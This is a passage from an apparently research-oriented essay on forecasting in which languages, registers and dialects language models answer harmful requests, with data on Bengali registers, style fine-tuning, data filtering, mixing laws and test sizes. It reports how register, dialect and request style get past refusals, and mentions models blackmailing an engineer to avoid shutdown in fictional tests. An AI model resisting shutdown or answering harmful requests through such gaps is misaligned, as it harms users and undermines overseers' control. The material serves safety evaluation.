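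The amount of English in the requests doesn't explain the result either. Latin letters made up 7.9% of the typical colloquial request and 18.1% of the typical official one, yet models were safer with the colloquial requests.

The safety training view predicts the order correctly, but the experiment changed more than the register. The formal requests read like newspaper assignments, while the colloquial ones asked a friend for help, sometimes in an emergency. Islam and colleagues read 200 of the answers to formal requests that gave partial or full help, and 194 were newspaper articles. The model may have responded to the apparent purpose of the request rather than to its formal grammar.

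In English, presenting the request as a researcher's raised the rate of partial or full help by only about three points on average, but some models shifted far more, in both directions. The rate rose from 57.8% to 97.0% in GPT-4.1 mini and fell from 89.0% to 44.2% in Gemma 3 12B. If the stated purpose has effects this large in Bengali, it could account for the whole difference between formal and colloquial requests. To test this, researchers would need formal requests with no newspaper purpose and colloquial requests with one.

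The size of the difference also depends on what counts as unsafe. About two-thirds of it comes from answers that gave partial help, which people find hard to judge. Two native speakers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.59 on whether an answer was safe and 0.29 on which of the four labels it deserved. An OpenAI safety classifier flagged 74.4% of the formal answers and 53.3% of the colloquial ones, which supports the main result. Meta's Llama Guard 4 flagged far fewer answers overall, with almost no difference between formal (22.4%) and colloquial (20.1%). None of the four labels covered misunderstood requests, so if models understood colloquial Bengali less well, it would look safer than it is.

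### Register against language

Islam and colleagues conclude that the choice of register matters more than the switch from English to Bengali. This is true of the averages, but not of several models that were fairly safe in English. These are the rates of partial or fully harmful answers for six of the models:

| Model | English, direct | Formal Bengali | Colloquial Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.5% | 37.9% | 14.7% |
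| Grok 4.3 | 8.1% | 32.8% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.5% | 87.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18.5% | 90.8% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.2% | 83.3% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 89.6% | 95.4% | 73.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less safe in both kinds of Bengali than in English, and the difference between the two kinds was small by comparison. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3 already helped with most of the English requests, so their safety could not fall much further, and both were safer in colloquial Bengali than in English. Averaging the two kinds of model understates the effect of language on a model with good English safeguards.

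The choice of register can reverse the result of a language comparison. On average, the 18 models were less safe in formal Bengali than in English, but safer in colloquial Bengali than in English. A benchmark written in only one register could therefore mislead a forecaster about the language as a whole.

The researchers also searched 12 open English safety datasets, containing 80,587 prompts, for 20 terms connected with harms in Bangladesh. They found one match, the word "dowry". *Yaba*, a local name for pills containing methamphetamine, never appeared, while "methamphetamine" appeared 290 times. This suggests that open safety data covers Bangladeshi harms poorly, although several of the 12 datasets are tests rather than training data. Poor coverage of these terms can't explain the difference between registers, because the formal and colloquial requests used the same local terms.

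### Dialect cues and stated identity

Evidence on dialects is much weaker. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) gave two models 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a short completion of each. In some versions the user claimed to be a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others the user gave no identity but worded the instruction in standard English, African American English or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

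Qwen3-VL 8B never refused. Gemma 3 12B failed to complete a sentence 1,743 times, but only 38 of these were explicit refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt:

| Version of the instruction | Evasions in 2,219 answers |
|---|---|
| Standard English, user says he is Black | 630 |
| African American English, no stated identity | 116 |
| Standard English, no stated identity | 95 |
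| Singlish, no stated identity | 16 |

The model evaded few requests in standard English when the user stated no identity, so most of the difference between dialect prompts and prompts with a stated identity comes from the identity statement. Haq and Saldías argue instead that dialect gets past safeguards that a stated identity triggers. Compared with standard English without a stated identity, which is the fair baseline, African American English led to slightly more evasions, and only Singlish led to clearly fewer.

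These results can't show whether models refuse harmful requests less reliably in a dialect, because the sentence openings were harmless and an evasion was nearly always a failure to help. The researchers also used only one instruction per dialect, which they drafted with a language model and checked against linguistic descriptions. A useful test would need harmful and harmless requests written in each dialect by its speakers, and the same requests in standard English for comparison.

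### Helpful training in one style

An experiment that changed the training data better supports the safety training view. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied styles such as asking for a list or a poem. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions with helpful answers, all in one style, and then tested it on harmful requests in several styles.

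The model became much more likely to answer harmful requests written in the style it had just learned. The effect was stronger when more of the training examples used that style, and it hardly mattered whether the style words came at the start or end of the request. Adding a small amount of safety data in the same style protected the model better than adding safety data in other styles. Across three models and six styles, this method preserved safety better than five alternatives.

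Adding data in a style therefore made the model less safe in that style, because the new examples were all helpful responses, with no refusals. A forecaster who counted only the amount of data in the style would have expected the model to become safer. The balance between helpful examples and safety examples in each style might be a better predictor. Newspaper prose could have the same imbalance if developers train models to write articles but not to refuse requests for harmful ones.

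Xiao and colleagues found signs of this in existing models. They took 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks and removed style wording such as "create a list of". Of 36 models, 32 gave unsafe answers more often to the full requests than to the shortened ones. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the style wording in requests that drew unsafe answers also appeared more often in that data. Comparing full and shortened requests is less convincing than the fine-tuning experiment, because removing "create a list of" can leave only a noun phrase, which gives the model less to comply with.

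### Changing the share of a register

Testing coverage directly requires changing a register's share of the text while keeping the total amount fixed. Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, did this for Québec French, though they tested comprehension rather than safety. They continued pretraining existing models on 30 million tokens of Québec French, varying the mix of formal text (literature, Wikipedia and news) and informal text (mostly web forums and social media).

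One test asked the models to match regional expressions with their meanings. CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, scored 27.5 out of 100 before the extra training. Its scores afterwards were:

| Formal share of the new text | Score on regional expressions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 35.7 |
| 75% | 33.9 |
| 50% | 33.7 |
| 25% | 32.2 |
| 0% | 28.2 |

The score fell at every step, with the largest drop when the researchers removed the last of the formal text. A second experiment suggests that the formal share mattered mainly because it determined how much literature was in the training data, not because the model needed a minimum amount of formal text. When they removed only the literary works from the full mixture and kept the total at 30 million tokens, the score fell from 33.7 to 28.3. Removing Wikipedia, a formal source twice as large, had no effect. The literary works probably contained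 the regional expressions in the test.

The amount of text mattered much less. Doubling the evenly mixed corpus to 60 million tokens raised the score by only 0.1. Training on informal text alone made eight of nine models worse at Québec expressions, even though all of it came from Québec sources. Roughly two-thirds of that text came from a single web forum, so the result may not hold for informal Québec French in general.

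The study also gives a reason to be careful with forecasts based on how well a model predicts text. The model trained without literature was the best at predicting held-out Québec text but nearly the worst on regional expressions. Khan and colleagues think leaving out the literature made the text easier to predict. In a safety version of the experiment, like the one proposed earlier for languages, researchers would also have to vary individual sources, or they could mistake the effect of one source for that of a register.

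### Can mixed training close the gap?

In another controlled study, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell correct medical answers from incorrect ones using a model's activations. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 500 exam questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, in four registers (a textbook, a patient's question, a clinical note and casual online speech). This produced 4,000 versions.

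Probes trained on the textbook register had an average AUC of 0.775 on new textbook questions and about 0.68 on the same questions in the other three registers. Training on an equal mix of all four registers, with no more questions in total, closed about two-thirds of that gap (0.061 of 0.095) and lowered the AUC on the textbook register by at most 0.03. However, a probe trained only on patients' questions did as well across the four registers as the mixed one (0.728 and 0.729), so covering every register wasn't necessary.

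The probe's ranking of answers carried over between registers better than its cutoff did. In one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register. This resembles the result for low-resource languages, where moving the cutoff for the harmfulness score often worked better than computing a new direction. The medical probes measured correctness rather than harm, so their results don't show that moving the cutoff would work for harmful requests in different registers, but they are a reason to try it.

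Changing the dataset mattered more than changing the register. The textbook probe's score fell by 0.12 on one other set of medical exam questions and by 0.21 on another, but by only about 0.03 on medical specialties left out of its training. If harmfulness scores follow the same pattern, a forecast that works across registers in one benchmark could still fail on another.

### Two opposed effects of scarce data on a subject

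Scarce data on a subject may have the same two effects that could explain Olmo's results in Greek and Amharic. The model may fail to recognise a harmful request, but it may also lack the knowledge to help with it. The rate of harmful answers depends on both:

unsafe response rate = (1 − refusal rate) × ability

Ability here is the fraction of unrefused requests that the model could answer in a harmful way. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

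| Coverage of the subject | Refusal rate | Ability | Unsafe response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 95% | 90% | 4.5% |
| Thin | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| Almost none | 20% | 5% | 4% |

The model is least safe in languages and subjects with a little training data, rather than none or a lot. A model trained on little Swahili text can still know chemistry from English. But if developers remove a branch of chemistry from the corpus in every language, the model has nowhere else to learn it, so a lack of data should prevent harmful answers more reliably for subjects than for languages.

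In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can create this ignorance on purpose. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed the 8.4% of main pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. The filter was deliberately broad, so it removed far more than the dangerous material.

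The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about this kind of biology when they judged each possible answer separately, and filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities. After 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, they still knew less than the unfiltered model. Models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it recovered it much sooner.

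This is good evidence that scarce data can reduce a model's ability to do harm. The results don't show how it affects refusals, because the models had no instruction or safety training and the tests measured knowledge. The filtered models could still use the answer when the researchers gave them a passage containing it, so a forecaster can't rely on a model's ignorance of a subject if the model can search the web.

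Filtering out toxic text has had less consistent results. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies, by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which safety-trained models were sometimes less robust to certain attacks when their pretraining data had been filtered for toxic or harmful content. Those researchers suggested that a model may need to have seen bad behaviour to learn to avoid it (the recognition effect), in which case filtering removes examples the model needs.

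O'Brien and colleagues propose that the outcome depends on what the filter removes. Precise scientific facts appear in few documents, so a model trained without those documents can't easily work the facts out. Abusive language and willingness to help with a crime don't require precise knowledge, so a model can pick them up from many sources. Filtering may mostly remove examples that would have helped the model recognise them. The explanation fits these studies, but nobody has tested it by filtering facts from one copy of a corpus and toxic text from another, then giving the models trained on each copy the same safety training.

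Results from BanglaSafe weakly suggest that the two effects vary by subject in ordinary models. For requests about dowry violence, 61.5% of answers were at least partly harmful but only 9.8% were fully harmful. For self-harm, the figures were 40.9% and 25.9%. Models may recognise requests about self-harm more often but also know more about the subject, which would make their answers more harmful when they fail to refuse. The comparison is inconclusive because the categories also differ in how easily an answer can meet the standard for "fully harmful".

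### Which safety training carries over

Developers can't write safety data for every register, subject and task, so it matters which kinds of training carry over to situations the data doesn't cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Nearly all the safety training for the company's Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats. The models misbehaved in fictional tests where they acted on their own using software tools, and could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

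The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved in three such tests:

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Situations like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better explanations of the behaviour | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
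| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data looked least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it. Yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely matched the tests. It also led to the best overall behaviour in a separate, broader set of automated audits. Training on situations like those in the tests improved the test results without a similar improvement in the audits, so the tests would have overstated how safe the model had become.

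Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely lower than with no additional training. A forecast based on the number of safety examples would not have predicted this.

These results seem to conflict with those of Xiao and colleagues, who found that safety data worked best when it matched the style of the test. But Xiao and colleagues were repairing refusal behaviour after narrow fine-tuning, while the Anthropic researchers wanted better judgement in unfamiliar situations. Explanations may carry over between situations but not between styles or languages, though neither study tested this.

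Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining where it has had little safety training. In their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were continuing a story about another AI. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though this material didn't resemble the tests.

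This idea could also explain the Bengali result. Newspaper articles about crimes often describe how the criminals did it, so a model that falls back on pretraining would include such details when it writes one. In that case, the content of the pretraining text in a register would matter more than its quantity. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect on values. They trained models on documents describing how a model should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents, and a forecaster who knew only the safety training data could not have predicted the difference.

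## Forecasting unsafe languages before release

To forecast which languages a new model will be unsafe in, a forecaster must estimate how much of each language it trained on, choose measurements that might predict its safety, and fit them to languages with known test results. The forecaster then runs a held-out test by predicting results for languages or models not used in the fitting. A forecast that passes can help the developer decide which languages to test directly.

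### Estimating the training mixture

A developer can look up its own mixture, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. Even a published breakdown of the corpus can mislead, because developers often show a model more of the smaller languages than the corpus contains. The usual method is temperature sampling:

training share of language i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

Here p_i is the language's share of the corpus and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the shares stay as they are, and higher temperatures bring them closer together. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists eight multilingual models with temperatures between 1.43 and 3.33. In a corpus of only two languages, one with a 0.1% share would get 0.8% of the training at the lowest of these temperatures and 11% at the highest. If the developer has no new text in that language, the extra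 training only repeats existing text, so effective exposure rises by less than the share does. One of the eight models, mmBERT, changed its temperature during training, so its languages had no fixed shares.

When developers publish nothing, researchers mostly fall back on Common Crawl, which gives the same forecast for every model.

A model's tokenizer gives more specific evidence. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Data Mixture Inference*. Many tokenizers start from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merge the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text. The finished tokenizer lists these merges in order, so each merge shows that one pair was at least as common as all the others at that point. Suppose that "th" makes up 2% of pairs in English and none in Swahili, while "wa" makes up 0.2% in English and 3% in Swahili. If the tokenizer merged "th" first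 and e is the English share of the text, then

2e ≥ 0.2e + 3(1 − e)

so English made up at least 62.5% of it. Thousands of such inequalities can narrow the estimate considerably. Hayase and colleagues concluded that about 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English.

However, developers can train a tokenizer on different text from the model, or reuse an old tokenizer for a new model. The method also estimates only shares, so a forecaster who wants token counts still needs the corpus size.

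The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the European Commission's 2025 template, developers give the amount of text in broad bands and describe the languages, but they don't have to give each language's percentage. This makes the summaries less useful for forecasting than they could be.

### Data-mixing laws

A data-mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss on each kind of text from the proportions of its training data. Developers use these laws to choose a mixture without training a full-sized model on every candidate. The best-known form is

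L_i = c_i + b_i exp(−Σ_j A_ij p_j)

L_i is the loss on language or subject i, and p_j is the share of the training data from source j. A_ij measures how much text from source j lowers the loss on i, so it covers both the effect of a language's own text and transfer from other languages. The constants c_i and b_i set the level of the loss and how far it can fall.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the formula in *Aioli* by training models on mixtures of sources such as scientific papers, books and computer code. The formula and a related one that updates during training fit well, with an average R² of 0.969. But existing methods that use such formulas to pick a mixture often estimated the A values badly, and none consistently did better than giving every source an equal share.

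Fitting the law takes at least one more training run than there are sources. For 60 languages, that means a minimum of 61 runs to estimate 3,600 values of A, with no runs left to check the fit. According to *Chameleon* (2025), which proposes a way to choose mixtures using less compute, the original work on the law used 20 mixtures at each of four model sizes.

The basic formula also leaves out model size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, include it by treating training as a division of limited capacity, the same idea that Gu and colleagues used to explain the jumps in their biography experiments. Each subject gets some of the model's capacity, and its loss falls as a power of the capacity it gets. The researchers worked out the division that minimises total training loss and arrived at

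loss = C + Σ_i K_i / (s_i^α_i × M^β_i)

M is the model's size, and s_i is the amount of training data relevant to subject i, including text from other sources. C, K_i, α_i and β_i come from fitting the formula to training runs.

Li and colleagues fitted this law to small models and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active at a time. That mixture scored 0.532 on a weighted average of benchmarks, compared with 0.526 for the best earlier law and 0.496 for a mixture designed by people. So these laws can be useful for models much larger than those used to fit them, although the gain over the earlier law was small.

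A forecast for rare languages would also have to extrapolate much further, to data shares far below those in this study. The five sources were English, Chinese, code, mathematics and reference material, and the researchers only raised or lowered each share by a fifth. A source with 20% of the data would have varied between 16% and 24%, so the runs provide no evidence about what happens at 0.01%.

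The choice of formula matters a lot at that level. The table below shows the part of the loss that depends on the share, relative to its value at 1%. It uses invented constants (A = 6 in the exponential law, α = 0.2 in the power law) and assumes that data in other languages doesn't help.

| Share of training data | Exponential law | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
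| 0.1% | 1.06 | 1.58 |
| 0.01% | 1.06 | 2.51 |

The two laws nearly agree between 10% and 1%, so a forecaster could hardly tell them apart using data from that range. Below 1%, the exponential law predicts almost no further loss, while the power law predicts a steep rise. Forecasts for larger models based on small ones can also be wrong near a critical share, whichever formula the forecaster uses.

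Theory doesn't settle the matter yet. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) derives a mixing law from the assumption that data sources share common, basic skills and differ in rare, specialised ones. That is plausible for code and mathematics in English. For languages it may be closer to the reverse, since their most common words differ but a rare fact about chemistry is the same in all of them.

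### From mixture to loss to refusal

A mixing law predicts loss. To forecast safety in a language, a forecaster must then use the loss to predict what the model can do in that language, and from that, whether it will refuse harmful requests.

Li and colleagues take the first of these steps with a second formula, which predicts accuracy on a benchmark from the losses on many sets of text:

accuracy = C + A / (1 + exp(k · L + B))

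The formula, in which L is the list of losses and k gives each one a weight, is an S-shaped curve, so accuracy changes slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle. Its predictions were close on 14 benchmarks. But the researchers fitted the curve to 80 saved versions of their models and checked it on 20 others from the same collection, and the check didn't involve a new language. An accurate fit needed losses on more than 200 sets of text, and a low-resource language may not have that many clean ones. Dai and Zheng also say that it isn't obvious how to get from predicted loss to performance on tasks.

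The step from ability to refusal is the weakest, because safety training comes in between. Neuwinger and colleagues showed how much safety training can change a model whose pretraining stays the same. More safety data also does not always make a model safer. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers mixed safety examples into training on school mathematics problems. A larger proportion of safety examples sometimes led to more harmful answers, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of risk.

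*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Brazilian Portuguese model, gives something close to a mixing curve for this last stage. Its developers varied the share of general examples in the safety training data from 10% to 60%. Safety on held-out requests stayed near its maximum up to 30% and began to fall at 40%. Refusals of harmless requests fell until 50%, then rose. The developers recommend 40%, where the model handled 93.8% of the harmful requests safely and refused 8.8% of the harmless ones. The curve covers one model in one language, and it concerns safety training data, not pretraining data.

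No published mixing law seems to go all the way to refusals. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, writes that alignment has no law comparable to those for loss. He proposes measuring the effort needed to bring a risk down to a fixed level as

effort = a × N^α

where N is the size of the model, and the effort could be the amount of safety training. In a pilot with Qwen2.5 models, α was −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for stated dispositions, meaning the attitudes a model expresses in multiple-choice questions. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, the estimate was 0.89, but too uncertain to classify. If these values held, doubling a model's size would multiply the effort by 0.97, 1.39 and 1.85. A law for one kind of safety therefore can't stand in for another, and none of these measurements varied the mixture of languages.

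### General accuracy as a predictor

A forecaster can skip the first links in the chain by measuring the finished model's abilities in each language. One way is to use sentence retrieval, described earlier. Measuring general accuracy is easier, because many exam-style benchmarks have already been translated and can be scored without a judge.

*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* reports a rank correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and unsafe response rates, which means that accuracy accounts for about half of the variation in rank (0.70² = 0.49). The figure appears to combine six models and ten languages, so some of the correlation may come from weaker models being less accurate and less safe in every language. That wouldn't help identify the languages in which a particular model is unsafe. The researchers also calculated the correlation on the full data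 and didn't use it to make predictions on held-out data.

### Tokens per word as a predictor

Tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens per word, takes even less compute to measure because it doesn't require running the model. A tokenizer built mostly on English splits words in other languages into many fragments, so high fertility is a sign of poor coverage. High fertility could also cause problems itself if the fragments make meaning harder for the model to pick up.

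In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this on sycophancy in 38 languages. They checked which of two prewritten replies to a user's opinion, one agreeing and one disagreeing or refusing, each model assigned a higher probability per token. The "zero-shot" tier contains five languages that are almost absent from the usual instruction training data, including Khmer and Lao.

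| Model | Preferred to agree, high-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The tier alone accounted for 32% to 72% of the variation between languages, depending on the model. Fertility was strongly correlated with sycophancy in the general-purpose models, but the correlation did not hold in Gemma 3 or in Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages. Shah and colleagues conclude that fragmented words cause the failures. Their evidence is a correlation, though, and developers who build a better tokenizer for a language usually also train on more text in that language.

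A model that understood nothing would choose between two replies roughly at random, so its rate would be around 50%. Most of the zero-shot averages are near that level, so they could mean that the models can no longer tell the replies apart, not that they have become more inclined to agree. This can't be the whole explanation, because several models exceeded 70% on safety-critical topics in some zero-shot languages.

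The definition of fertility causes another problem. The researchers counted words by the spaces between them, but Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Thai, Chinese and Japanese are normally written without spaces between words. A whole phrase then counts as one word, so fertility looks very high however good the tokenizer is. A better measure would compare the number of tokens in a sentence with the number in its English translation.

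Zhang and colleagues used that ratio for their MultiJail requests and found almost no correlation (0.011) with τ, the extra difficulty of a request in a particular language. But τ leaves out the language's general difficulty, where an effect of fertility would most likely appear. *IndicSafe* also provides limited evidence. It rules out poor script coverage as a cause of unsafe behaviour in South Asian languages because two tokenizers could represent all of the text. Those tokenizers came from models other than the ones it tested, and a tokenizer can represent every character of a language while still cutting its words into small pieces.

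Fertility may therefore be useful as a quick warning for general-purpose models. Nobody has shown that it predicts refusals.

### Results from related models

A developer can also use an older or smaller model's test results to forecast how unsafe a new model will be in each language. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* reports unsafe response rates for plain HarmBench requests in ten languages, which can be used to test this approach. The simplest forecast assumes that the larger model will have the same unsafe response rate in each language as the smaller one. The baseline for comparison is the larger model's average rate in the other nine languages, which uses no information about the language being forecast.

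| | Llama 3.1 8B used to predict 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B used to predict 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation across languages | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Average error of the forecast | 8.6 points | 14.1 points |
| Average error of the guess | 12.8 points | 11.3 points |

Both smaller models ranked the languages fairly well, but only the Llama forecast beat the guess. The Qwen forecast missed most badly on Swahili. The 7B model answered 17.0% of the Swahili requests harmfully, the same as for German, while the 14B model's rate was 39.5%, its highest in any language. The larger model may have understood enough Swahili to give harmful answers that the smaller one couldn't. The judge may also have made mistakes, and the researchers hadn't found a Swahili speaker to check its labels.

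Language rankings from one company's model don't reliably carry over to another's. The ranking for Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.63 with the ranking for GPT-4o and −0.39 with the one for Claude Sonnet 4. Both commercial models had such low rates of unsafe answers that a few answers could change their language rankings.

Safety test results in English are a poor guide to results in other languages, according to Neuwinger and colleagues. Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful answers to the 200 original English requests from HarmBench, but answered 13.7% of the translated ones harmfully. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was lower in translation, at 5.3% compared with 13.0% in English. Across their eight models, the rank correlation between the English and translated results was only 0.33 on these requests, but 0.79 on a second set of 500. English tests can therefore give some information about which models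 are riskier, but they can't show which languages are.

### Held-out languages and held-out models

Zhang and colleagues ran the most thorough held-out tests, using their item response formula to predict individual answers. They left out one language at a time, then one model family at a time, and finally a random fifth of the data. The AUC measures how well the predictions separate safe answers from unsafe ones.

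| Basis of the prediction | Unseen language | Unseen model family | Random fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for the language | 0.500 | 0.541 | 0.529 |
| Average for the model | 0.701 | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| Average for the model in that language | 0.500 | 0.541 | 0.711 |
| Average for the request in that language | 0.500 | 0.863 | 0.894 |
| Formula without τ | 0.875 | 0.807 | 0.887 |
| Full formula | 0.875 | 0.834 | 0.939 |

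The 0.875 for unseen languages comes entirely from some models being safer than others and some requests being harder to refuse, so it doesn't show that the formula can forecast which languages a model is unsafe in. With no data from a language, the formula can't estimate that language's general difficulty, the model's particular weakness in it, or which requests become harder to refuse in it. It uses only the model's overall robustness and the request's difficulty in English, so the result is the same with and without τ.

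The simpler methods in this test were also easy to beat. Those that rely on averages from the unseen language had no data to average, so they scored exactly 0.500. The researchers didn't try the average for each request across the other nine languages, which would have been a fairer comparison and might have scored nearly as well as the formula.

For an unseen family of models, how often the other families answered the same request safely in the same language was a better predictor (0.863) than the full formula (0.834). A forecaster who has results for other companies' models could start there with a new model. They could use those results to rank the requests, but not to estimate how safe the new model is overall.

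A language's average barely helped predict individual answers, with an AUC of 0.529 in the random test and 0.531 when the researchers pooled the data. Adding the language to the model's average raised the AUC only from 0.701 to 0.711. Differences between languages can still matter. If a model answered 4% of requests harmfully in one language and 8% in another, users of the second would face twice the risk, but knowing the language would give an AUC of only 0.59.

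AUC is therefore the wrong measure for this purpose, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. A forecast could have the same AUC in a language where 2% of answers are harmful as in one where 40% are. A developer needs to know how far each language's predicted rate is from its measured rate, and to compare that error with the error of a simple guess, as in the Llama and Qwen example.

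### How many requests a direct test needs

A forecast also has to compete with simply testing the model. If a model's true rate of refusals or harmful answers is R and the test has n independent requests, the standard error of the measured rate is

standard error = √(R(1 − R) / n)

If none of the n answers are harmful, the highest true rate of harmful answers compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the u that solves (1 − u)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n.

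| Requests | Standard error at a 50% rate | Standard error at a 10% rate | Upper limit after no harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 6 points | 11.3% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3 points | 3.0% |
| 300 | 2.9 points | 1.7 points | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.9 points | 0.3% |

A hundred requests in a language are enough to show that safety training has largely failed there, but detecting smaller differences between languages takes more. A tester needs about 430 requests in each language to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% rate of unsafe responses from a 10% rate.

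*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same 75 requests in six languages, using free translation and judging software so that a student could repeat the work on a laptop. The model gave harmful answers to none of the requests in English and to 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the other five languages combined, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test was too small to rank those five languages. Each had only five to eight harmful answers, and eight out of 75 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 20%.

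By these calculations, a forecast with a typical error of 10 percentage points is about as informative as a test with 25 requests when the true rate is 50%, or 16 requests when it is 20%. The Llama forecast above was roughly that accurate. A forecast would need a typical error of 5 points to match a test with 100 requests at a 50% rate.

Running the test also takes little computation. A test with 300 requests in each of 60 languages produces 18,000 answers. If each answer is 500 tokens long and the model has 8 billion parameters, generating them takes about 1.4 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, using the common estimate of two operations per parameter for each token. Pretraining one model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, more than 800 times as many, and a mixing law for 60 languages would need at least 61 such runs. Even with an automated judge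 ten times the size of the tested model, the test would take little more than 1% of the computation of one pretraining run.

Extra requests reduce only random error, so they can't correct for a biased judge or bad translations. Many versions of one request also provide less information than the same number of different requests. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 200 original requests into a benchmark of 216,486 prompts, but any kind of harm missing from the original 200 is also missing from the benchmark.

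### What a forecast can add

A forecast is more useful before pretraining than after, because there is no model to test yet and the developer can still change the data mixture. A rough warning that the model will be much less safe in Hausa than in Swahili could be enough to justify collecting more Hausa text or planning more safety training in Hausa. Once the model exists, testing it directly is much better than forecasting, provided the developer can translate prompts into the language and judge the responses.

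A forecast can also help developers decide which languages should get expensive tests. Neuwinger and colleagues describe recruiting native speakers for this work as costly and slow. If writing one good request takes ten minutes, writing 300 in each of 60 languages would take 3,000 hours, before anyone checked them or judged the answers. Writing them only for the ten languages with the worst forecasts would take 500 hours.

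Automatic methods can replace some of that labour. Neuwinger and colleagues' software also swapped foreign names and groups in the requests for local ones. Native or fluent speakers of 11 languages rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness. They agreed with 91% of the labels on harmful prompts, but only 65% of those on supposedly harmless ones. On average, seven of the eight models gave fewer harmful answers to the localised HarmBench requests than to the plain translations, although the localised versions exposed some failures that the translations did not. In *TukaBench*, by contrast, requests that people had adapted or written locally drew more harmful answers than translated ones. Swapping names and groups automatically may therefore not be enough to replace a native writer.

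A sensible plan would combine the two methods. The developer could run 100 machine-translated requests in every language the model supports, recording refusals, harmful answers and misunderstandings separately. Native speakers could then write and judge new requests in three groups of languages: those with high rates of harmful answers, those where the model often misunderstood, and those where the forecast and the test disagree, since either could be wrong. If a language is forecast to be unsafe but the test finds almost no harmful answers, the model may be safe in that language, or it may misunderstand the requests too often to give harmful answers.

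The native writers should also test a few randomly chosen languages that were forecast to be safe, because testing only those forecast to be unsafe would not reveal the failures the forecast missed.

Forecasting is more useful when tests must also cover dialects, registers and subjects, because the number of combinations grows quickly. Sixty languages, three registers and ten kinds of harm make 1,800 combinations. At 300 requests per combination, that is 540,000 requests. A model could still answer them all, but nobody could write and check that many by hand.

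### What developers report by language

Forecasters need safety results for each language to fit and check their methods. Developers have the most complete results, but few publish them in a usable form. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, from August 2025, lists accuracy on translated exam questions in more than a dozen languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but it breaks down its main refusal results by type of harm rather than by language. An outsider can use such a report to calculate a predictor, but can't check the prediction without refusal results for each language.

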